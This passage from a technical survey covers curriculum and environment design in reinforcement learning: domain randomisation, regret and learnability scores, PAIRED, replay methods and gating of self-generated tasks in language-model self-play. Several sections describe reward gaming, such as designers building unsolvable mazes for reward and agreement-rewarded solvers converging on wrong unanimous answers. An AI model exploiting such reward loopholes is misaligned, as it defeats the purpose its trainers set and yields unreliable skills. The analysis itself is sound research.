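The strongest result here is that all ten policies trained on the fixed wide range failed to learn anything useful, even though the range included the low-friction settings in which the other methods began. A policy may be unable to learn if it starts with a wide range, even if it could handle the same range after gradual widening.

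DORAEMON's lead over LSDR is less certain on the real arm than in simulation. It succeeded in 18 of 30 runs and LSDR in 14. If the two were equally good, DORAEMON would lead by at least this much about 22% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The evidence is even weaker because the 30 runs come from only ten policies. By the same test, DORAEMON's 18 to 8 lead over automatic domain randomisation would come up only about 1% of the time if those two methods were equally good.

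LSDR succeeded more often than automatic domain randomisation but left the box further away on average, so its failures must have been much worse. Many failures of automatic domain randomisation were probably near misses.

Tiboni and colleagues blame LSDR's results on its measurements across the whole prior, which made the runs differ widely. They also object to LSDR's use of average return to guide the distribution. One disastrous run in an impossible environment can greatly lower the average, but it counts as only one failure in a success rate. If the success rate must stay at or above 0.5, the median run still meets the engineer's standard, however badly the others fail.

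Outside robotics, *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used DORAEMON to train a laser controller. DORAEMON performed about as well as hand-tuned uniform ranges, which is a good reason to use it if an engineer would otherwise have to do the tuning.

### Where widening gets stuck

The fallback is the riskiest part of DORAEMON. When the success rate drops below the floor, the designer stops maximising entropy and instead picks the nearby distribution with the highest success rate. Maximising success is the same objective that put 98% of the probability on the empty room in the maze example. A brief fallback does little harm, because the step limit slows the shift and widening resumes once the success rate recovers.

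Tiboni and colleagues suspect that long periods of backtracking sometimes settle in an easy region, where the policy forgets what it learned in harder environments. Its success rate would then fall again as soon as the range widened, triggering another fallback. In one run on the walker, the distribution's entropy fell from 9.93 after 5 million steps to 8.46 after 15 million, and its shape visibly changed.

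They also tested versions without the fallback, which struggled to stay above the floor as the range grew, while the full method stayed close to it. Yet keeping to the floor did not always raise the success rate over the whole range, which is the ultimate goal. They suggest that penalising the policy for moving too far from the best one found so far might reduce forgetting.

Widening methods also need a starting point where the policy can learn to succeed. If every run fails, every term in the importance-weighted sum is zero, so the designer estimates a success rate of zero for all distributions and cannot tell which direction is easier. For the box-pushing arm, Tiboni and colleagues avoided this problem by starting all the adaptive methods at low joint friction, well below the centre of the range, because higher friction made it hard for the policy to earn any reward early on.

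The much wider ranges in the GoFlow experiments probably exposed this weakness. Earlier methods assume that the centre of the range is solvable, but Curtis and colleagues note that this is false for some of their tasks. At the centre of the humanoid's range, each hand has a mass of 15 and the torso only 12.5. This would explain why both widening methods failed on the humanoid, even though Curtis and colleagues tried success floors for DORAEMON as low as 0.005. Uniform randomisation did much better, presumably because it sometimes drew a humanoid with light hands.

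An engineer who roughly knows the real robot's parameters can start the range there, as OpenAI did with its calibrated hand. The shape of the distribution is a harder problem. DORAEMON uses separate Beta distributions, which, like the box, handle trade-offs between parameters poorly. Curtis and colleagues found DORAEMON's constrained optimisation hard to combine with a more flexible neural network, so their method, GoFlow, went back to tuned weights.

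## Rewarding the designer for regret or learnability

LSDR and DORAEMON both restrain a designer that would otherwise favour easy environments. Researchers in unsupervised environment design instead take collapse as a sign that the designer has the wrong reward, so they replace it. A good reward should be zero both for trivial environments, where the policy has nothing left to gain, and for unsolvable ones, where no policy could gain anything. Regret and learnability meet both conditions. In the four-maze example, only these two rewards were highest for a corridor the policy could learn from.

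### Why a designer paid for failure builds sealed mazes

The obvious way to get harder environments is to set the designer's reward to the negative of the student's return. This is called minimax training, and the designer is called a minimax adversary. The idea comes from robust control, where engineers want a controller that copes with the worst possible disturbance.

In the four-maze example, this reward led the designer to choose the sealed room, the only maze for which it keeps being rewarded no matter how much the student practises.

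Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with the simulated hopper. Their designer applied extra torque to the hopper's joints, and the limit on that torque rose over 300 rounds from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to its full strength. After that, the minimax designer kept the student's reward at zero for the rest of training. A permanent limit might have prevented this, but an engineer would have had to find the right one by hand.

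Minimax training can also favour useless policies. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Minimax picks the first because its worst score is higher.

Maximising the average return has a different flaw, because it can favour a policy that fails in one environment over a policy that succeeds in all of them. In a second example, a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five rivals scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, a different one for each rival. With equal weights, the rivals have a higher average, 80. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at least one rival always averages 80 or more.

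Minimising the largest regret gives the sensible answer in both examples. The policy that scores 75 everywhere has a regret of 25 in each environment, while each alternative has a regret of 100 in the environment where it fails.

### A second student

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows in a complex environment. Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second student, in a method called PAIRED (short for protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design). The protagonist is the student that the engineer wants to train, and the antagonist is allied with the designer. Each round goes as follows:

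1. The designer builds a maze.
2. Both students attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The designer and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

In an impossible maze both students fail, so the difference is zero and the designer earns nothing. It also earns nothing if both succeed equally well. To earn a reward, it has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist either can't solve or solves less well.

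The maze reward also favours easier mazes among those the protagonist fails. A student that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). If the limit is 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.93 for a 20-step solution and 0.46 for a 150-step one. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the designer earns about twice as much for the shorter one. The designer should therefore build the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and move to a harder one once the protagonist has learned it.

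### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's policy in PAIRED minimises worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist are also making the best joint response to the protagonist. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A policy that minimises worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable environment if two further conditions hold. First, some policy must be able to succeed in all of them. Second, the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure must be larger than both the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures. A policy that succeeds in every solvable environment then never has a regret larger than the greater of those spreads, while failing in a solvable environment gives a regret at least as large as the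 gap. Minimising worst-case regret therefore rules out such failures, without anyone having to specify which environments are solvable.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. Without the joint best response, they can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist performs poorly.

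Their maze reward also breaks the condition that the gap between success and failure must exceed the spread among successes. Successes earn between 0.1 and 1 and failures earn 0, so the gap is 0.1 and the spread is 0.9. A policy could minimise its worst-case regret and still fail mazes that take nearly all the allowed steps. A smaller bonus for speed would fix this. If successes earned between 0.6 and 1, the gap would exceed the spread and the designer would still earn more for easier mazes.

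### PAIRED's results in 2020

In the maze experiments, the student saw only a five-by-five patch of a grid with 169 free squares. The designer placed the student, the goal and up to 50 blocks. Dennis and colleagues tested the students on mazes drawn by a person, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax students in 10% and students trained on random blocks in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED students reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

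These results established the field, but random training now does much better than it did then. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, January 2026) reports that students trained on random mazes solved a test maze also called Labyrinth 51% of the time. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but part of PAIRED's early lead probably came from weak baselines.

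One version of PAIRED, in which the designer moved through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each, failed. The longest routes its students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this designer, which starts out making random choices, produced mostly impossible mazes. When every maze earns zero reward, the designer can't tell which changes would help. Giving no reward for impossible mazes removes the incentive to build them, but a designer that starts out building them may never learn to make solvable ones.

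### Why the designer is hard to train

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why PAIRED performs worse than its theory suggests. The designer makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, and nothing indicates which choices produced it. The two students also keep changing, so the same maze may yield a high reward at one point in training and none later.

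They found two ways training goes wrong. In one, the designer's policy loses entropy and settles on a narrow set of designs. When PAIRED could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became sparser during training, and its students did badly in the test mazes.

The other occurred in a car-racing game, where the designer sets up to 12 points that define a track. It found tracks that favoured the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist handled easily. The designer had no incentive to build harder tracks, because the easy ones still produced a large difference between the students' performance. These tracks met the definition of high regret, since the protagonist could have done better on them, but practising on them didn't help it improve.

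Mediratta and colleagues tried two remedies. They added an entropy bonus to the policies of the designer and both students, and they trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions. The table shows the average success rate in 12 test mazes after training with a budget of 25 blocks, over five runs per method.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
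| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Replay of random mazes | 64% |

The entropy bonus was the more effective remedy on its own, and imitation helped only when combined with it. Supporters of a wide prior can fairly point out that the bonus is a regulariser, so changing the reward hadn't removed the need for one. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the designer, because the students received the bonus too.

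### Choosing from random levels

The last row of the table covers *Prioritized Level Replay*, which chooses among random levels (the field's usual word for environments) instead of training a designer. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues connected this approach to PAIRED's theory in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021).

They noticed that the original method also trained the student on each new random level, which weakened its guarantee. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share p of the training comes from levels that maximise regret. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is then within 2(1 − p) of the best possible. When p is one half, that margin is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed 1.

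Jiang and colleagues therefore used new random levels only for scoring and updated the policy only on replayed ones. In the racing game, this version trained on half as much data as the original and did better on copies of Formula 1 tracks. In the mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. As with PAIRED, the theory assumes an equilibrium that training may never reach.

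Replay adapts quickly because it can switch to a different stored level in one step, while a designer's network changes gradually. But replay can choose only from levels the random generator supplies. That generator serves as the wide prior p(z), so replay seldom finds useful levels if they are rare under p. A later method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, which helps it reach levels that random drawing would miss.

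### Two stand-ins for regret

Without an antagonist, replay methods must estimate regret another way. They usually use the student's value network, a second neural network that predicts V(s), the total reward still to come from the current position. Jiang and colleagues proposed two scores based on V(s).

Positive value loss measures how often, and by how much, an attempt went better than V predicted:

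(1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0).

T is the number of steps, and A_t, the advantage at step t, is a weighted sum of the later prediction errors. A positive A_t means things went better than expected from that point on.

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the highest return that the student has ever achieved in the level, R_max:

(1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t)).

Both scores are usually low for an impossible level, since the student never does better than expected and R_max stays at zero. But they are also often low for a solvable level that the student nearly always fails. *TRACED* (2025) lists several other scores researchers have tried, including the policy's uncertainty about its next action.

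*No Regrets*, by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, tested whether the two stand-ins for regret pick useful levels. The student was a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. The researchers calculated both scores for 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered.

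A method that relies on these scores therefore spends much of its training on trivial levels, which regret was supposed to prevent. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to the value network. The robot sees only its surroundings, so the network has trouble predicting how an attempt will end, and its errors feed directly into both scores.

### Scoring levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed using the success rate directly. Learnability, r(1 − r), has a simple interpretation for pass-or-fail tasks. The success rate r is the chance of getting a useful positive experience, and 1 − r is the room left for improvement. Their method, sampling for learnability, works as follows with its default settings:

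1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate each level's success rate and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Update the policy 50 times, drawing half the levels from the stored set and half at random.
4. Start again with 5,000 new levels.

A level that the policy never solves scores exactly zero, however noisy the measurements are. Impossible levels can get into the stored set only if fewer than 1,000 levels score above zero.

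To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels and found those where each policy did worst. They then ran the policy again on those levels, so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't lower its score. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but the learnability method did clearly better on the hardest levels.

They also tested a perfect regret score. If success always earns 1 and failure 0, regret in a solvable level is 1 − r. A designer that used this score and drew only solvable levels did about as well as the learnability method. Without that restriction it did poorly, because 1 − r is highest in unsolvable levels, so the designer became a minimax adversary.

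This is the strongest argument for learnability over regret. Regret is a good guide if something else identifies the impossible levels, whereas a designer rewarded for learnability avoids them automatically. However, that designer also avoids solvable levels that the policy has never solved, even though they have the highest possible regret, until practice on other levels has produced a first success.

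Rutherford and colleagues tested only deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. They suggest that the variance of the return might measure learnability in other tasks. Their method also needs extra simulation to measure success rates, which adds little time in a fast simulator but could add a lot in a slow one.

### When a language model writes the levels

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, applies learnability to a language model that writes levels as Python programs. The student plays Craftax, a survival game in which it must gather resources and make tools before it can explore deeper floors. Given an existing level and information on how well the student is doing, the language model writes a variation of that level.

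A level can be a parent only if the student succeeds on it at least half the time and succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every variation of it written so far. The program favours eligible parents with high learnability. It also uses learnability to decide which old levels to replay, and spends a fixed 20% of training on the ordinary game.

Craftax rewards simple actions such as eating, so the student could ignore a level's goal and collect easy rewards. The success rate would then stay low, and the level would look too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore also added a large bonus for reaching the goal, so that the success rate measured ability again.

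After 2 billion steps, the student averaged a return of 48.6 in new worlds. The best comparison method, ordinary training with no curriculum, reached 41.6. Selecting Craftax's random worlds by learnability did no better, although that method made fewer policy updates. A good measure for selecting levels seems to help little if none of the available levels teach the skills the student lacks.

When Mitsides and colleagues chose parents at random, the average return fell only to 46.4, but the success rate against one late-game enemy dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%. When the language model could set only each level's goal, and not its starting conditions or rules, the average return fell to 42.8. Most of the gain in average return therefore came from letting the language model write more of each level, while choosing parents by learnability mattered for the hardest skills.

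Mitsides and colleagues also point out that learnability can stay high when there is nothing to learn. If a level's outcome depends on a coin toss, the student's success rate stays at one half however long it trains, so the level keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for such a level.

### A new estimate of regret

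Mead and colleagues returned to regret in 2026 because they found that learnability could miss rare, complex levels. They added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most randomly drawn mazes, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key. The student learns most from the few where the door blocks the only route and it has to fetch the key first.

PAIRED also can't find the mazes that would teach its students to use a key. Both students train on the same mazes, so if neither has learned to use the key, both fail and the estimated regret is zero. The designer then gets no reward for building such mazes, and the students never learn to use the key.

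The new score, maximised negative advantage, looks for attempts that were going well and then went wrong. Suppose the student reaches a position from which it usually earns 0.8, but then wanders off and fails. If the maze is deterministic, a better policy could repeat the same moves and continue from there, so the best achievable return is at least 0.8. For n steps from step t, the highest such value is

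V_n^max(s_t) = the largest of R_k + γ^k · V(s_(t+k)), for k from 0 to n.

R_k is the reward collected in the first k steps, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The estimated regret is this maximum minus what the student had after n steps:

G_t^(n) = V_n^max(s_t) − (R_n + γ^n · V(s_(t+n))).

As n increases, the estimate depends less on the value network's predictions and more on chance in a single attempt. Mead and colleagues combine the estimates for all n, using a weight λ, as (1 − λ) Σ λ^n · G_t^(n), and average the result over the attempt.

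This calculation compares the three scores, with λ at 0.95 and no discounting. In a mastered maze, the value network predicts 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 over four steps, and the student earns 0.9. In a half-learned maze, where the student has earned 0.9 before, the network predicts 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and the student fails. The sealed maze looks the same to the student as the half-learned one, so the network makes the same predictions.

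| Attempt | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | New score, before the solvability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the mastered maze | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Failure in the half-learned maze | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Failure in the sealed maze | 0 | −0.55 | 0.60 |

The new score is zero for the mastered maze, where both older scores are positive because the value network underestimated the return. It is also high for the half-learned maze even after a failed attempt, while positive value loss would be zero there unless the agent succeeded.

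The last row shows that this score can be wrong when a maze is unsolvable. The lower bound on the best return holds only if the value network's predictions are accurate. In the sealed maze, the network keeps predicting a positive return because similar places in its training usually led to a goal, but no policy can earn any reward there. A designer trained to maximise this score could therefore raise its reward by building sealed mazes that look open.

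Mead and colleagues prevent this with their shortcut of treating never-solved levels as unsolvable and giving them a score of zero. This brings regret closer to learnability, which is also zero for levels with no successes. The two scores still differ on a level that the student solves one time in twenty, where learnability is only 0.05 but the new score can be high.

### Building the maze while the student explores

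The same paper also changes how the designer works. In dynamic environment generation, or DEGen, the maze starts empty, and the designer fills in squares only as they come into the student's view, so it spends no effort on squares the student never sees. The designer receives part of the score after each move, so it can more easily tell which choices made the maze hard.

DEGen also needed regularisation. Mead and colleagues added an entropy bonus on the designer's choice of which square to fill next, and a KL penalty on its choice of what to put there. The penalty pulls the second choice towards a fixed distribution that gives walls and empty squares a probability of 48.5% each, and the goal, key and door 1% each.

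They tested the methods on mazes drawn by a person and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives success rates averaged over eight runs. The number after "Key" is the width of the training mazes in squares, and "new" means maximised negative advantage.

| Method and score | Plain | Key, 13 | Key, 17 | Key, 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – | 0% |
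| Sampling for learnability | 88% | 68% | – | – | 2% |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | – | – | 13% |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | – | – | 36% |
| Replay, new | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | – | – | 51% |
| ACCEL, new | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen, new | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% | 49% |

The replay rows give the best evidence for the new score because they differ only in the score used. In the small key mazes, success rose from 29% with maximum Monte Carlo to 84% with the new score.

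DEGen matched replay with 17-square training mazes and succeeded almost twice as often with 21-square mazes, presumably because random drawing rarely produces a useful maze that large. Every student received the same number of updates, but in the small mazes a DEGen run took about 26 hours and a replay run about 7. Nobody knows how well replay would do in the largest mazes with nearly four times as much training.

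In Sokoban, the new score did much worse than maximum Monte Carlo when combined with ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a bias towards easier levels helps there. The learnability method reached only 2%, probably because the student solved so few random levels that almost every score was zero.

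Even with the new score, a designer that builds the whole maze in advance produced students that solved only 34% of the plain test mazes, compared with 76% for students trained on random levels. Mead and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of variety in the designer's mazes. With either of the older scores, DEGen did no better than random levels, so it needed both the new score and the new way of building mazes.

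### What a good score leaves out

Regret and learnability are computed for each environment separately. A maze gets the same score whether the designer has built a thousand like it or none. The expected score is linear in q, so the distribution that maximises it still puts all its probability on the top-scoring environment. In practice, variety comes from other mechanisms. Sampling for learnability stores 1,000 levels and draws half its training levels at random, *Dreaming in Code* reserves time for the ordinary game, and PAIRED and DEGen use entropy bonuses.

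*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds novelty to the score, so the designer selects levels for both novelty and regret. Its method, CENIE, records the situations the student has met in earlier levels and the actions it took there, then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to this record. A level counts as novel if it leads the student into situations and actions that the record barely covers. Measuring the student's experience is more useful than comparing level layouts, because two mazes with different walls may demand the same moves.

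Novelty measures what is new to the student, which may not be what the student will need later. Jiang and colleagues warn that no method of this kind can prepare a student for conditions the designer cannot create. An engineer still has to decide which features of the environment the designer controls.

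## Filtering generated tasks before training on them

A designer rewarded for regret or learnability usually has to infer from failed attempts that a level is impossible. If the environment is a computer program or a website, running it is a more direct check. Supporters of filtering training data with this check argue that what enters the data matters more than how the system rewards it.

One reason is speed. A reward changes what the proposer writes, but only gradually. A proposer that earns nothing for broken tasks may still write thousands of them before its weights change much, and the solver trains on them in the meantime. A gate keeps them out from the first step. It also has no penalty weight to tune. If F(z) is 1 for tasks that pass and 0 for the rest, the solver trains on

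q(z) · F(z) / Σ q(z) · F(z),

which is the proposer's own distribution without the rejected tasks.

In the four-maze example, a designer rewarded for failure gives the sealed room 87.9% of the probability after ten steps. If a gate rejects the sealed room, the same designer gives 98.2% to the long corridor, almost exactly as the designer rewarded for regret does. But a gate that checks only solvability doesn't help a designer rewarded for success, because the empty room passes the check and still gets 98.2%.

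### Python as the gate

Absolute Zero uses both a filter and a carefully chosen reward. The proposer sees several of the model's earlier tasks and has to write a different one. Python then runs the new task's program. If the program fails, the task never reaches the solver and the proposer gets a reward of −1.

The proposer's reward for a valid task is 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate, except that it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Unlike learnability, this reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right. It is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved half the time.

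Zhao and colleagues found that training this way on code alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 10.9 points, and that of a code-specialised version by 15.2. Larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. These results show that the combination of gate and reward works, but not which of the two kept training stable.

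### Seven combinations of gate and reward

Pu and colleagues separated the two in May 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a program and an input, and the solver predicted the program's output 16 times.

The solver was rewarded in one of two ways. A grounded solver earned 1 for an answer that matched the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. An agreement solver's answers were never checked. Instead, each answer earned the fraction of the 16 answers that gave the same result, so an answer that appeared eight times earned 0.5.

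The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. If the proposer was grounded, the solver succeeded by matching the interpreter's output. If it was ungrounded, the solver succeeded by matching the output the proposer had claimed, right or wrong.

With the gate on, the system ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, it admitted any response it could parse.

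They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. The model had never seen this language, so habits from pretraining could not explain the results. The table shows the accuracy at predicting outputs.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
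| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the Python results, the choice of reward changed accuracy by only four points when the gate was on, and even a solver whose answers nobody checked did well. With the gate off, all four models ended up far worse than before training. The gate made the same difference when the models had to find inputs or write code. Pu and colleagues report one figure per combination, with no spread across repeated runs, but a gap between 0.67 and 0.007 is too large to be luck.

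The results for the small language are less dramatic. Its test had 150 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about four points. The gated models gained between 7 and 10 points, but the difference between 0.58 without a gate and 0.60 with one is too small to distinguish from noise.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without it. The second conclusion covers only a narrow range of rewards, because every proposer in the experiment received the most reward when the solver always failed. The same incentive leads a maze designer to build an unsolvable maze. They did not test learnability, or Absolute Zero's rule of giving the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver never gets right. A better proposer reward might have delayed the failure, though there are reasons to doubt that it would have prevented it.

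### How agreement rewards wrong answers

The agreement solvers failed because they could earn full reward without being right. Suppose nine of the 16 answers are the same wrong number, five are correct and two are one-off mistakes. Each answer with the common wrong number earns about 0.56, each correct answer about 0.31 and each one-off mistake about 0.06. Group relative policy optimisation converts these rewards to scores of about +0.8, −0.6 and −2.0. Training therefore makes the common mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely.

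Once all 16 answers agree, each earns the maximum reward of 1 and every score is zero, so training does nothing to correct the solver if the shared answer is wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and the true accuracy on the training tasks. In the ungated Python runs, the gap reached almost 1, its largest possible value, within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers nearly always agreed but were wrong.

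With the gate on and an ungrounded proposer, the gap stayed close to zero, even though the solver's reward was the same. This is probably because, when a program has a definite output, a model that reasons correctly will reach the same number each time, while its mistakes will often differ. If a program has no definite output, there is no correct answer to converge on, and the solver can settle on whatever it happens to say most often.

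### When a program has no single answer

The grounded solvers were not rewarded for agreeing on wrong answers, but they also failed in Python. Without the gate, the training pool filled with programs that have no single right output, and the system graded the solver against whichever output the interpreter had recorded.

A program that prints a random digit shows why this is harmful. Suppose the recorded digit is 7 and one of the solver's 16 answers is 7. That answer scores about +3.9, while a correct answer on a task the solver gets right half the time scores +1. The algorithm is designed to learn a lot from rare successes, which is sensible for a hard problem, but here it strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

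The reward encourages the proposer to write more of these programs. The solver fails on a random digit about 90% of the time, so the proposer receives a reward of about 0.9. A learnability reward would be only 0.09 for the digit, but it would still reach its maximum for a program that prints the result of a coin toss, where Absolute Zero's reward would be 0.5. A better reward alone might therefore not have fixed the ungated runs.

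Running each program twice can also miss randomness. On its own, that check would accept the coin toss half the time and the random digit one time in ten. Five runs would reduce the coin toss's chance of passing to one in 16, but would require more computation.

An uninformative reward explains why the grounded solvers stopped learning, but not why their accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. It may have fallen because the proposer and solver share weights, so training the proposer to write erratic programs also changes the solver.

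In the small language, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The interpreter always gives the same output for the same input, so a lucky guess can't be mistaken for skill. The gate mainly removes expressions that fail on at least one of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero. If such an expression has no answer, all of a grounded solver's attempts earn zero reward, so every score is zero and the task wastes time without changing the weights. An agreement solver can still earn full reward by giving the same answer 16 times, which would explain why only the agreement solvers got worse.

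### An accurate proposer can speed up the failure

In the ungated Python runs with an agreement solver, training failed in fewer steps when the proposer had access to the truth than when it did not. Pu and colleagues call this result the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Access to the truth was therefore not a good substitute for a gate in these runs.

An ungrounded proposer can earn full reward by claiming a wrong output that the solver never matches, so it has little incentive to write good programs. A grounded proposer gains no reward from false claims. Pu and colleagues argue that it therefore writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that a solver rewarded for agreement learns to give unanimous answers fastest on such programs. The solver still has no access to the truth, and its reward depends only on agreement. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

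This explanation needs more support. Pu and colleagues state elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which suggests that clean programs should slow the failure. The final scores in the small language, 0.38 for the grounded proposer and 0.18 for the ungrounded one, are also evidence against it. The safer conclusion is that an accurate proposer doesn't protect a solver that learns from agreement.

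### The KL penalty in every run

All of these runs also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. In language-model training, this penalty usually discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Because the same model writes and solves the tasks, the penalty restrains both its tasks and its answers, but it did not prevent the ungated Python runs from failing.

This shows only that a weight of 0.01 was not enough, because Pu and colleagues did not vary it. That penalty was probably very weak. In the maze example, a penalty on D(q‖p) left the empty room exp(1/β) times as likely as the sealed room. With β at 0.01, that factor is exp(100), or about 10^43. The formula is only a rough guide here, since the algorithm rescales rewards and training stops long before the optimum, but a penalty this small can easily allow collapse.

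A larger penalty weight would have kept the proposer closer to the original model, but the original model also writes some broken tasks. A penalty can keep the share of broken tasks from growing, but it can't separate them from good ones, so the system also needs to check the tasks themselves.

### When no program can check the task

Mathematics questions in ordinary language are harder to check than code. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines R-Zero, a self-play system that filters questions by how often the solver's answers agree. The share of R-Zero's generated questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

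R-Zero keeps a question if between 30% and 80% of the answers match the most common one, in order to exclude questions that are too easy or too hard. However, this filter increased the share of invalid questions in the training data. A question with missing or contradictory information tends to produce scattered answers, so it can look like a valid question of medium difficulty. Validity therefore has to be checked separately from difficulty.

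To measure the damage, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two matched sets of questions. One contained 507 invalid questions, and in the other a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had repaired them while trying to keep their difficulty the same. Training went equally well at first, but the final average across seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. This is more direct evidence than a comparison between whole systems, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of validity, because the stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways.

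*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) tries to filter questions without an outside checker. The model that wrote a question has to solve it again in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier intentions, and the question passes only if the model reaches the same answer. A second check discards questions that the student already answers consistently. This should catch many ambiguous questions, but if the model makes the same mistake twice, the question will pass with a wrong answer.

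Formal verification is at the other extreme. It proves that a program does what its specification requires for every permitted input. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used it for Rust programs in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. The proposer writes a specification, and a checker confirms that it is well formed. The solver then writes a program with a proof, and only solutions that pass the verifier enter the training data.

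The verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it sometimes fails to confirm a correct one. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver to imitate accepted solutions and did not penalise rejected ones, since a penalty could have taught it to avoid correct programs. Wrongly rejecting a solution in this set-up loses some data but does not teach the solver an error, as wrongly accepting one would.

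A 3-billion-parameter solver that started from 274 problems and also trained on new ones solved 25.3% of a separate benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained only on verified solutions to the original problems. On another benchmark, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. Both solvers had the verifier, so the comparison shows the value of adding new tasks when a reliable verifier filters them, but not the value of the verifier.

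Even a perfect check of solutions doesn't show whether a task is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a compiler checks every mathematical proof, but the proposer can still learn to write degenerate problems.

### Websites where half the tasks were impossible

Researchers have also begun to filter whole environments. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 500 websites for training agents that shop, book and fill in forms. The sites looked plausible, but agents could complete only 48.6% of the 6,842 tasks.

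One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. Its price was $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page. The add-to-cart button changed the page but left the cart empty, and no button at the checkout could mark the order as placed, so no agent could have completed the task.

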